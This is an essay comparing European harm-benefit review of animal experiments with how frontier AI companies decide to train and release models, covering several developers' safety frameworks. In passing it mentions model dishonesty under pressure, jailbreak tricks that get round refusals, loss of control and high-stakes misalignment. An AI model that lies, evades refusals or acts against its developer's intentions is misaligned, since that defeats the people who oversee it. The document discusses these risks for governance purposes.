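# Harm-benefit analysis for decisions to train or release frontier AI models

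## What harm-benefit analysis is and which AI decisions it could govern

Harm-benefit analysis is a structured judgement of whether a project's expected benefits justify its expected harms. European countries use it to control research on animals. Before a scientist may start an experiment, a public authority must decide whether the knowledge or treatment that might result justifies the suffering the experiment will cause. Someone must make the same kind of decision before an AI company trains a large new model, lets its own staff use it or releases it to the public. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call these "go/no-go decisions" and argue that much of the danger from advanced AI could stem from a small number of them. As used here, the term also covers decisions to restrict or delay a project.

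The Home Office, the British ministry that licenses animal experiments, describes its procedure in an advice note, *The Harm–Benefit Analysis Process* (2015). Officials estimate the likely harm to the animals and the likely benefits of the project, then determine whether the benefits justify the harm. The last step is a matter of judgement. *Harm-benefit analysis*, a guidance page from the RSPCA, a British animal-welfare charity, describes the assessments as contestable and liable to change with public attitudes.

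Before a reviewer weighs harms against benefits, an applicant must apply the Three Rs of replacement (avoid using animals), reduction (use fewer) and refinement (hurt them less). *Solving the riddle by puzzling it out* (2025), a study by researchers in Vienna and New York, treats this order as essential because only harm that the applicant cannot avoid can be justified. Applied to AI, the rule would require a developer to put its safeguards in place before the reviewer weighs the remaining risk.

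### Weighing, risk assessment and fixed limits

Economists' cost-benefit analysis resembles harm-benefit analysis but works differently. The analyst puts a money value on every gain and loss and adds them up. Under the usual test, the Hicks-Kaldor criterion, a project passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose a new road is worth £10 million to drivers and costs the householders beside it £6 million in noise. The road passes even if nobody compensates the householders.

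The Animal Procedures Committee's *Review of Cost-Benefit Assessment in the Use of Animals in Research* (2003), written by independent advisers to the British government, says that this test, among other things, does not apply to animal experiments, because nobody can compensate an experimental animal even in principle. Some of the people the committee consulted made the related complaint that it is unfair for the animals only ever to lose. The committee received 340 responses and found very little support from any side for using a formula. It also agreed with a respondent that choosing an animal experiment because it was cheaper would be quite unacceptable.

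Compensation makes more sense in AI, where most of the victims would be people. A developer could compensate a firm that lost money to an AI-assisted fraud, but not the people killed in a biological attack. A review that converted both harms into pounds would hide that difference.

Risk assessment is narrower than either kind of weighing. Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and they consider benefits only when deciding how much risk to accept. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including opportunities, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, counts only harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give the safety standard priority for frontier AI, and risk has that meaning here too. To take an example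 from Koessler and colleagues, an assessor might find that releasing a system adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. That finding would complete the risk assessment without establishing whether the system's benefits justify the added risk.

A fixed limit settles the matter in advance. The general name for such a rule is a risk acceptance criterion, and often it is a number:

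- In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.
- In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

Many industries add a rule for risks between two such figures, which requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Neither the figures nor the rule depends on how beneficial a particular activity is, so an airliner carrying transplant organs has to meet the same figure as one carrying holidaymakers.

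When a regulator uses a fixed risk limit, it considers benefits earlier, as it sets the limit. Maritime regulators did this openly, using aviation as their model because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record. They used company revenues to estimate how much society benefits from aviation for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues see a problem with using this method for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific advances.

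A company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, whatever the estimate, and the argument for a risk limit is that it prevents this rationalization. But a limit is only as good as the estimates compared with it, and estimates of frontier AI risk are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to inform decisions, not determine them, and rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are the levels of capability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Developers' policies mostly use capability thresholds, although Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for Risk Reports, in which the company has to judge whether benefits justify the risks.

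The Animal Procedures Committee took a similar view, reading British law to mean that the minister must consider the balance of harm and benefit but need not follow it. That reading leaves room for moral considerations other than consequences, so a reviewer can use both tools on one project without contradiction.

### The duty to weigh, from 1986 to 2010

The UK's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* requires a licence for anyone who carries out a scientific procedure that may cause a living vertebrate pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm, and a project licence for the programme of work. Harm-benefit analysis originates in section 5(4), which requires the minister to weigh the programme's likely adverse effects on the animals against its likely benefits when deciding whether to grant a project licence. The project must also serve a purpose on a closed list, such as treating disease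 or advancing biological knowledge, and the applicant must have adequately considered methods that use no protected animals. The Act originally limited project licences to five years.

People soon called this duty the "cost-benefit assessment", although the phrase does not appear in the Act. The committee disliked the implication that the assessment involved money and followed a formula. By 2015 the Home Office was using the term "harm-benefit analysis".

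The consultation also revealed a disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. One camp held that nobody has a general right to experiment on animals, so a licence is an exemption that the scientist must justify. Another saw animal research as generally permissible and thought regulation should merely make it as humane as possible. The committee thought the structure of the Act fitted the first view better. The same disagreement exists in AI policy. If building a more capable model is ordinary business, critics have to show why a company should stop, but if it exposes outsiders to serious danger, the company has to make its case first. Adopting harm-benefit analysis from the British Act would put the burden of proof on developers, and some would object to that before they objected to any detail of the procedure.

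Article 38 of Directive 2010/63/EU, which the European Union adopted in 2010, makes harm-benefit analysis part of project evaluation, the review that every member state must carry out before animal research begins. However, *Solving the riddle by puzzling it out* reports that only 6 of 30 European countries examined had produced guidance on how to do the analysis.

### The decision points in AI development

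A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence at the time. Definitions have had to allow for newer models overtaking older ones. Koessler and colleagues note that the British government replaced "today's most advanced models" in its definition with "the most advanced models". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. It counts changes in tools, permissions and operating environment among the things that shift the boundary. A reviewer's approval of a model as a chatbot therefore does not cover the same model with access to a company's email and bank account.

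The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as posing systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues think a threshold like this is useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but too crude for deciding whether a project may proceed.

A developer could decide not to proceed at several points between the idea for a model and its use by the public. The table lists these points. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

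| Decision point | What the developer decides | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Whether to spend the computing power that produces the model | It can stop the run or delete the weights, but not the money spent or the methods learned |
| Internal deployment | Whether its own staff and systems may use the model | It can cut off access, but the work the model has done remains |
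| Restricted release | Whether selected outsiders may use it | It can close their accounts, but they keep what they obtained |
| General release | Whether anyone may use it on the developer's servers | It can withdraw the service, at growing cost as customers come to depend on it |
| Open-weight release | Whether anyone may download the weights | It can delete its own download page, but not other people's copies |

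A model need not pass through all of these, and the evidence differs from one to the next. Before a training run, there is no model to test, so a reviewer has only forecasts and facts about the run itself, such as the amount of computing power, which is easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk. After training, a reviewer can examine the model, but by then the company has paid for it and wants to use it.

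According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know far less about how companies make these decisions than about their public releases. Some researchers suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for such decisions. A review that began only at public release would miss any harm a model did during internal use.

Whether a developer can reverse a decision depends mostly on who holds the weights. While the weights stay on its own servers, the developer can restrict or switch off the model, and Ziosi and colleagues list halting deployment and recalling models from the market among the proper responses to unacceptable risk. Open-weight release and theft both end that control permanently. Theft could therefore make a training run or an internal deployment irreversible without any decision to release the model,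 so the review should cover the security of the weights from the start.

At least one team has discussed in a paper whether to release its model's weights. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) introduced an early open-weight language model, and its developers concluded that the benefits of release outweighed the risks, partly because the model was unlikely to contribute much to research on more capable systems. Their argument is reasonable, but they were judging their own model, and they said the argument depended on the circumstances of that release.

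Experience with animal licences suggests that one approval should not cover several of these decisions. The Animal Procedures Committee found it implausible that anyone could carefully assess large licences covering many kinds of study under one general theme, because nobody knew at the time of application in what circumstances the work would take place. Some research establishments therefore took fresh advice whenever significant new work began under such a licence. A licence for a general-purpose model would be about as broad as a licence can be, so permission to train the model should not count as permission to release it.

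### Why compare the two fields

In both animal research and AI development, an applicant who stands to gain from going ahead asks to impose harm on others for an uncertain benefit. The scientist wants results and a grant, and the developer wants revenue and a lead over its competitors. The RSPCA warns that harms to animals are "often underplayed, and benefits exaggerated", and recommends involving people who have no vested interest in the outcome. Koessler and colleagues describe the same pressure in AI, where a company can arrive at the risk estimate it wants because such estimates are uncertain and partly subjective.

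An applicant with an interest in the result can still be right. The committee pointed out that careers are at stake in animal-protection organisations too, and that a reviewer should examine the publicly defensible reasons for a project, not private motives. But a legal duty to weigh harms and benefits doesn't guarantee that the weighing will be honest. The British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, a campaign group, told the committee that as long as the process stayed secret it would "reflect the aspirations and values of researchers and industry". There are decades of experience in animal research of how well formal review withstands this pressure, and both the successes and the failures could be useful to AI.

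The main difference is that an animal experiment does fairly predictable harm to a limited number of animals, while a frontier model may do no serious harm, or may do catastrophic harm to people nobody could have identified beforehand.

Nobody appears to have proposed using the animal-research procedure to decide whether a company may train or release a frontier model, so the analysis here is new and the procedure is untested for this use. The nearest precedent has a different purpose, protecting the AI. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) consider systems that might be conscious and so might suffer. They suggest drawing on the Three Rs, for instance by experimenting on simpler systems, and argue that any proposal to develop conscious AI should undergo a specific kind of cost-benefit analysis. The greater the expected benefit, above all knowledge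 that could protect such systems in future, the more harm it can justify. They doubt that anyone could quantify either accurately, so they offer rough rules, including that large-scale deployment of probably conscious systems is very unlikely to be justified. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which is also concerned with protecting AI systems, suggests the committees that oversee animal research in American institutions as a partial model.

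Other researchers have tried to bring ethics review to AI to protect people. *ESR* (2021), short for Ethics and Society Review, responds to a gap in American ethics review. University boards review research on human subjects, but most AI research never reaches them because they do not count studying an algorithm as studying a human being. For internal deployment, Ziosi and colleagues report suggestions that developers learn from the rules for biological agents and toxins, nuclear reactor research and new medical devices.

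## How European law requires an animal project to be reviewed

Suppose an immunologist at a European university wants to know whether blocking a signalling protein slows joint damage from arthritis. She plans to induce arthritis in 180 mice, give half of them an antibody against the protein, and keep 60 healthy mice for comparison. The arthritic mice will be lame and sore for some weeks, so she proposes a severity classification of "moderate", one step below the highest. Her application would have to meet the requirements of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), which each member state applies through its own law.

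Under Article 36, a researcher may not begin a project until the competent authority, the body designated by her country, has authorised it. Authorisation requires a favourable project evaluation. A country may assign evaluation and authorisation to different bodies. The European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024), which covers the EU and Norway from 2018 to 2022, counts 363 bodies that evaluate projects and 202 that authorise them. France has 89 evaluating bodies and two authorising ones, while Ireland has one of each. The Commission warns that large numbers of authorities make inconsistent decisions more likely, especially where each handles few applications.

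### What the applicant submits

The immunologist submits a project proposal, a summary for the public and information on a set list of topics. She has to explain why she needs live animals, how she has applied the Three Rs and what pain relief the mice will get. She must also define humane end-points, the signs of suffering at which staff will take a mouse out of the experiment, usually by killing it.

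The European Commission's *Working document on Project Evaluation and Retrospective Assessment* (2013) provides much of the practical detail. It is non-binding guidance, drafted by an expert group and endorsed by the national authorities. The group advises authorities to limit yes-or-no questions and to ask applicants to explain, describe or demonstrate. The immunologist might have to name the databases she searched for non-animal methods, give the date of each search and justify using 240 mice on statistical grounds. For arthritis studies, the group suggests soft bedding and food on the cage floor, where a lame mouse can reach it.

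The experts also listed common faults in applications. Applicants make unrealistic claims of benefit, or claim benefits unrelated to the project's stated objectives. They leave out their track record, which an evaluator needs to judge the chance of success, or describe the procedures too vaguely for anyone to estimate the harm. If the immunologist wrote that her work could lead to a cure for arthritis, her claim would be unrealistic. She would do better to write that the study will show whether the protein drives joint damage in mice and that, if it does, drug developers will have a new target to investigate.

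### What the evaluators must check

Article 38 sets three criteria. The project must have a scientific or educational justification, or a legal requirement behind it. Its purposes must justify using animals, and its design must make the procedures as humane and environmentally sensitive as possible. To verify this, the evaluators have to:

- evaluate the objectives and the predicted scientific benefits or educational value
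- assess whether the project complies with the Three Rs
- assign a severity classification to the procedures
- carry out a harm-benefit analysis
- assess the case for anything that needs special justification, such as using monkeys or stray animals
- decide whether and when the project needs a retrospective assessment.

A project can therefore fail review before anyone weighs harm against benefit. If an established cell-culture test could answer the immunologist's question equally well, the evaluators should not approve the use of mice, however valuable the answer would be.

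In the harm-benefit analysis, reviewers ask whether the animals' suffering is "justified by the expected outcome", and they must take ethical considerations into account. The Directive ties the harm to that outcome and treats benefit to people, animals or the environment as something that may eventually follow, so a study can pass even if knowledge is the only thing it is certain to produce.

Evaluators can also improve a project without refusing it. Norway gave the European Commission two examples. One applicant planned to test mice for signs of depression by hanging them by the tail. The evaluator questioned whether the test was valid, and the applicant switched to a less severe one. In a diabetes study, another applicant had assumed too large a margin of error, and correcting it reduced the number of mice. Norway chose these cases itself, so they don't show how often evaluators make such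 improvements.

### Who evaluates

The authority must consider expertise in four areas in particular: the relevant field of science, experimental design, veterinary practice and animal husbandry. The list does not include expertise in ethics or in valuing benefits to society, although the evaluators must take ethical considerations into account. The European Commission's expert group partly fills this gap by recommending an outside lay member to represent ethical and societal concerns. An AI review panel of engineers and security specialists would have the same gap.

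The law in six countries requires evaluators to complete the recommended training module on project evaluation or its equivalent. Another 10 countries require this by policy, and 12 do not require it.

The evaluation must also be impartial and the process transparent, within the limits set by confidentiality and intellectual property. The expert group says a review by the applicant's colleagues alone is "highly unlikely to meet the requirements". The research may matter to the institution's reputation and finances, which could influence everyone who works there, including the evaluators. The group suggests declaring conflicts of interest and removing the applicant's name from the papers. By this standard, a panel of an AI developer's employees could not give final approval for the developer's model.

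### What the law leaves open

The Directive has classes for severity but no scale for benefits, and it gives evaluators no weights or rule for a close case. Suppose seven people evaluate the arthritis study and agree on every fact: moderate suffering for 180 mice, an even chance of a clear result, and existing drugs that already help many patients. Four of them think the harm is justified and three do not. The immunologist would get a favourable evaluation in the 11 countries that decide by majority vote, but not in Poland, which requires two-thirds. Another 11 countries decide by consensus, so the panel would have to keep talking. In Germany and Portugal, an individual normally evaluates the project, so the result could depend on who received the file.

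Under the European Commission's guidance, evaluators should preferably reach consensus, but a simple majority is acceptable, with dissenting views recorded. Before weighing harms against benefits, they should also be satisfied that the applicant has applied the Three Rs as far as possible and that any exemptions are scientifically justified. They should understand what the benefits are and when they might arrive, confirm the severity, quantify the harms, and judge how likely the project is to succeed.

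For the weighing itself, the guidance offers a formula:

Justification = (importance of objectives × probability of achievement) ÷ harms to animals

The formula shows whether each factor raises or lowers the result. Doubling the chance of success, for example, has the same effect as halving the harm. But the formula has no units and no pass mark. If the panel gives the arthritis study 6 out of 10 for importance, a probability of 0.5 and 3 out of 10 for harm, the result is 1. If it scores harm out of 100 instead, the same harm scores 30 and the result is 0.1. The expert group accepts that simply assigning numbers cannot produce a yes or a no. It also recommends a coloured version of Bateson's cube, a diagram that combines harm, benefit and likelihood of success, but the colours mainly show how much scrutiny an application needs. Green means that approval is likely, while amber and red mean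 that the application needs much more detailed consideration.

The experts also declined to rank the benefits. They noted that some people put human health before animal health, or safety testing before teaching, but found no common agreement to base a ranking on. They did say that if drugs for a disease already exist, this may count against a project that would cause a lot of suffering.

In the European Commission's survey, 21 countries said they give evaluators tools for consistent harm-benefit analysis. This seems to conflict with the finding, mentioned earlier, that only 6 of 30 countries had produced guidance on how to do it. The most likely explanation is that many of the tools are forms or checklists. Evaluators who fill in a form with one box for harms and another for benefits have to consider both, but the form doesn't help them compare the two.

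### A composite method

*Solving the riddle by puzzling it out* is an attempt to provide that help. The researchers assembled a method from the parts they found useful in seven guidance documents, six from individual countries and one from the European Commission. They wanted a middle course between two existing approaches. One is for committee members to discuss a project without fixed criteria, which is flexible but can lead to different treatment of similar projects. The other is to score harms and benefits and apply set weights, which is consistent but too rigid for unusual research.

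Once a project has satisfied the Three Rs, the method has four steps:

1. Rate the outcome, meaning what the researchers will know afterwards, as low, intermediate or high. The applicant describes the knowledge and assigns it to one of the purposes the Directive permits. A funding body's peer reviewers or outside specialists check that the design can deliver it.
2. Rate the harm by the severity class of the worst-affected animal. The applicant also reports how many animals fall into each class, an idea from the Austrian guidance.
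3. Rate the benefit, meaning what the knowledge might achieve in the world, as negligible, low, significant or substantial. Questions from the British guidance ask who will benefit, how and when.
4. Find the project's square on a grid of four harm classes by three outcome ratings. Red means that the harm outweighs the outcome, and green means that the outcome at least balances the harm.

The benefit rating and secondary factors, such as the species and the total number of animals, can shift a project only within its square. The immunologist's study would go under moderate harm and, if the design is good, perhaps a high outcome. The number of patients she hopes to help could not move it to a different square.

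The researchers give a causal reason for weighing harm against outcome instead of benefit. The immunologist cannot learn what the protein does unless the mice suffer, and with too few mice she would learn nothing, but more suffering would not make a drug more likely to follow. Weighing harm against outcome is a good defence against inflated promises, and it fits the wording of Article 38. It would also be useful for AI, where a developer can demonstrate what a model does but can only predict what society will gain from it. The drawback is that two equally rigorous and equally painful studies could land in the same square even if one concerns a crippling disease and the other a question that interests a few specialists.

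The method also has no separate step for ethics. The researchers argue that authorities must decide according to law, so a reviewer may not refuse a project because of a moral theory that the law does not contain. This is a sound answer to someone who would reject all animal research, but it is less convincing in a close case, where the law permits either decision and the evaluators still need a reason to choose one. The researchers acknowledge that working committees still need to validate the method.

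### The decision and what follows it

The authority has 40 working days from receiving a complete and correct application to evaluate the project and tell the immunologist its decision. It may extend this once, by up to 15 working days, if the project is complex or spans several disciplines. In 2022 a quarter of decisions took longer than 40 days. The share ranged from zero in Poland to 92% in Slovenia, which had begun counting days before applications were complete. Authorities blamed complex projects and poor applications, but also staff shortages and committees that met too rarely.

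If her application succeeds, the authorisation names the university, the people responsible and any conditions. It covers only the procedures that the evaluators examined, at the severity they assigned, and lasts no more than five years. Article 40 allows one authorisation to cover several generic projects, but only for tests that regulations require, or for production or diagnosis by established methods. About 3% of authorisations were of this kind. A new frontier model is far from an established method, so on this principle each one would need its own review.

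Her country must then publish the project summary, which is anonymous and describes the objectives, the predicted harms and benefits, the number and types of animals, and how the project complies with the Three Rs. To make the summaries searchable, the European Commission (2020) introduced a common template and required countries to upload each summary to a central database. Countries now have six months to publish. The duty applies only to authorised projects, so the public usually learns of a study after the decision, when it is too late to object.

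Suppose that a year later the immunologist wants to let the arthritis run for eight weeks instead of four. Because the change may make the mice suffer more, Article 44 requires an amendment and another favourable evaluation. A switch to a gentler way of giving injections would need neither. The rule is weaker when the authorisation holder alone decides whether a change could increase suffering, and the European Commission found that this seems to happen in some cases. The same problem would arise if an AI developer could decide for itself whether giving an approved model new tools or permissions required a new review.

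An authority may withdraw an authorisation if the researchers do not keep to it, provided this does not harm the animals' welfare. Authorities withdrew 57 authorisations in five years, compared with nearly 75,000 projects authorised.

### How many projects fail, and how much the animals suffer

The European Commission publishes the number of refusals for the EU and Norway as a whole:

| Year | Authorised | Refused | Share refused |
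|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15,166 | 744 | 4.7% |
| 2019 | 16,212 | 803 | 4.7% |
| 2020 | 15,217 | 1,090 | 6.7% |
| 2021 | 14,945 | 608 | 3.9% |
| 2022 | 13,222 | 480 | 3.5% |

A refusal rate below 5% in most years could mean that the evaluators are lenient. It could also mean that researchers drop weak projects before applying, or revise them when an evaluator raises questions, as in the Norwegian cases. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because the totals do not separate projects that failed the harm-benefit analysis from those that failed for other reasons, and no summaries of refused projects are published.

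The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) records 8.08 million uses of animals for research, testing, routine production and education in the EU and Norway in 2023. An animal is counted again each time it is reused. Researchers reported the suffering as mild in 51.9% of uses, moderate in 36.3% and severe in 8.7%. The remaining 3.1% were non-recovery procedures, in which the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic. The immunologist's arthritic mice would be counted among the moderate uses, of which there were about 2.9 million.

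Total uses of animals fell by 10.1% between 2018 and 2023, and the share classed as severe fell from 10.9%. Project evaluation may have contributed, but regulators also adopted alternatives to animals for several kinds of safety test during those years, and the statistics do not separate the two effects.

### Britain and the United States

The immunologist would find the British system familiar, because Britain amended its 1986 Act to comply with the Directive and kept those rules after leaving the EU. Her university's review body would look at the proposal first, and the Home Office would then decide whether to grant a project licence for up to five years. The Home Office handles every application in Great Britain, so she would not face the regional differences possible in France or Spain.

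In the United States, the main review would take place inside her university. The head of the university appoints an Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee, which must include a veterinarian and at least one person with no other connection to the university. The committee checks that the researcher has considered alternatives and will limit pain, but federal rules do not require an explicit harm-benefit analysis like the one in Article 38. An AI company that set up an internal release board with one outside member would be copying the American arrangement rather than the European one. The American rules also depend on the species and the source of funding. The federal Animal Welfare Act does not cover mice bred for research. Federally funded studies on them still need a committee's approval, but a privately funded arthritis study might need no review under federal law.

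## How frontier developers decide now, and where benefits enter

Suppose an AI company has trained a model that is very good at designing proteins. Drug researchers want to use it, but after testing it, the company cannot rule out that it would also help a biology student make a known pathogen. The company needs no licence to release the model in the EU or the United States, so it decides under a policy it wrote itself, whereas the immunologist needed a public authority's permission before she could experiment on mice.

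Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the policies of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. They counted five as leaders in model capability: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. All five start from risk, testing what a model can do, adding safeguards and judging the risk that remains. The companies differ on whether benefits may affect the decision. Anthropic has to state in writing whether the benefits justify the risks, while OpenAI leaves benefits off the list of factors its reviewers consider.

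### Testing, safeguards and remaining risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tests models in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. Staff send the results to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The protein model would probably reach the "High" level for biology, which means it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI would then need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it or giving access only to vetted laboratories. A model at the next level, "Critical", needs safeguards even during development, and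 OpenAI must halt work on the model until the company has specified them.

To decide whether the safeguards are good enough, the committee considers the model's capabilities, the associated risks, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The value of new drugs is not one of these factors. If a second model posed the same risk but was useful only for writing advertisements, the committee would have no reason under these rules to treat it differently.

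Usefulness does enter indirectly. OpenAI asks the committee to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the committee should prefer a safeguard that blocks pathogen design to one that blocks all biology. OpenAI also attaches no number to the word "sufficiently", so a committee member who thinks the drugs are very valuable could accept a little more risk without mentioning them.

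In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The framework covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as well as harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm, the safeguards and a safety margin. It has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had, and the protein model is in the same situation. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and lists foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning might no longer hold. Listing these conditions is good practice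 because a later reviewer can see when to reopen the decision. But the framework gives no figure for acceptable risk and does not mention benefits in the step where OpenAI decides whether to accept the risk.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company revised in April 2026, has three stages:

1. **Anticipate.** Staff describe the capabilities they expect, the planned release, the intended uses and the anticipated benefits. They also pick comparable models to measure the new one against.
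2. **Evaluate and mitigate.** Staff usually test a version of the model without safeguards. Two executives then rate its risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical, and staff add safeguards to match.
3. **Decide.** Reviewers assess the risk that remains. An executive approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards.

Meta would rate the protein model as high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the company's disaster scenarios, such as a small group with little skill carrying out complex biological work. Meta could then release the model only with safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate. This condition would apply regardless of what staff wrote about new drugs at the first stage.

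Unlike OpenAI, Meta gives examples of what would be enough. One is a test of requests for information that could help develop biological weapons. A model rated above moderate should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use common tricks to get round its refusals. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them. They are useful because outsiders can dispute them. The second looks low, since a model could give unsafe answers to 60% of the requests that use these tricks and still meet it.

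The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels, which are capabilities that bring a "heightened risk of severe harm". Stelling and colleagues found that the company defines neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". For models that reach these levels, Google DeepMind uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

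The tests that come before any weighing of harms and benefits also involve judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). A reviewer comparing benefits with this kind of risk therefore starts with an uncertain estimate of the harm.

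### Benefits without a procedure

Meta's framework has a page on assessing benefits. It describes the potential benefits to society as the reason for developing advanced AI, and explains why they are hard to measure. Benefits and harms often arrive at different times. The value of a scientific advance is hard to quantify, and other discoveries may contribute to it. Even when the company can put a dollar figure on a gain, someone has to judge how much that gain matters to society. Evaluators of animal research face the same problems and still have to reach a decision.

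Meta concludes that it should consider both benefits and risks, but it gives no method for doing so. It doesn't say who should assess the benefits or at which of the three stages to compare them with the remaining risk. Its published report on a new model must describe the risks, the tests, the safeguards and the rationale for the decision, but it need not revisit the benefits that staff anticipated at the start, so a reader could not tell whether those benefits affected the decision.

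The most practical use Meta gives for considering benefits is to avoid safeguards that would destroy them. For the protein model, this could mean giving trusted researchers fuller access while the public version refuses dangerous questions. The Norwegian evaluators did something similar when they improved experiments instead of refusing them. Meta comes closer to weighing benefits against harms in cybersecurity. If a model's hacking skills pass a threshold, the company studies how much they would help defenders compared with attackers, and considers giving defenders special access.

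xAI goes further. Its framework of August 2025 sets numerical limits for deployment. A model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. But xAI adds that the expected benefits of a model may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Its example is a model with dangerous hacking skills that would help defenders more than attackers.

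This clause has a sensible purpose, since a benchmark measures only part of a model's effect on the world, and a strict limit could keep a useful defensive tool from the people who need it. But xAI can invoke the clause after it has seen a bad result, when it has the strongest reason to find large benefits. A promised benefit could then move a model from failing to passing, whereas in the composite method for animal research it could shift a project only within its square on the grid. xAI could limit the danger by writing down the benefits it expects, and the evidence for them, before it runs the test.

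Google DeepMind also leaves room to consider benefits. According to Stelling and colleagues, it assesses risk "holistically" and balances "safety with innovation", without specifying how. Innovation is at best a rough stand-in for benefit, since a product can be innovative and do little good. A new way of making online games harder to stop playing would count as innovative, as the protein model surely would.

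### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic is the only one of the five with a clear rule that it must address benefits in writing. The company introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic has to include the following in each report:

- the catastrophic risks it considered and how they could come about
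- evidence of what each model can do and how it behaves
- the safeguards in place and how effective they are
- the absolute risk that remains from each threat, and the overall risk
- whether, and if so why, it believes the benefits justify the risks
- its plans for monitoring the risks, and a review of earlier reports and decisions.

The fifth item, the risk-benefit determination, is the closest thing in these policies to the harm-benefit analysis in Article 38. The steps also come in a similar order, since Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after safeguards before it considers whether benefits justify that risk.

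However, the rule is only one sentence long and doesn't specify which benefits count, who should receive them, how likely they must be or what evidence Anthropic needs. The company could have met the requirement by writing that the protein model would speed up medical research and that this justified the risk. The immunologist's evaluators would have asked for more, including when the benefits might arrive.

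The policy also doesn't specify what happens if the answer is no. Presumably the executives who approve the report would then change their plans, but the Directive requires a favourable evaluation before work can start.

A larger weakness is that the determination could appear months after the public began using a model, because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. Suppose it released the protein model a week after one report. If the model was significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic had already analysed, the company would have to publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but the policy does not require this analysis to cover benefits. By the next report, customers would depend on the model, and Anthropic would find it harder to conclude that the release had been a mistake.

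Internal use raises the same difficulty. A report must cover a model that Anthropic uses only internally if the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from automated research or from high-stakes misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions where the consequences could be grave. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. When Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, it must discuss in the next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information. Many animal projects get no such review. The review would be more useful if Anthropic also had to record the expected benefits beforehand, so that it could later check whether they had occurred.

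Anthropic must add analysis to its report if it both finds that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry and defends going ahead partly by arguing that its marginal risk is low. The analysis must cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the risk assessment, what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and the benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier.

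Those benefits can include considerations related to Anthropic's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy, which are a different kind of benefit from a new drug. A company with a leading model may well do better safety research, and governments may listen to it more. But nearly any release helps a company keep its lead, so the same argument could support nearly any release. The company also makes money from its lead. To test the claim, a reviewer could ask which research needs this particular model, whether a limited internal deployment would be enough, and how much the research is likely to reduce the risk.

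### Who recommends and who signs

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues look for weaknesses, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then give final approval. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what Anthropic will do about development and deployment. They have to share the decision only afterwards, with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

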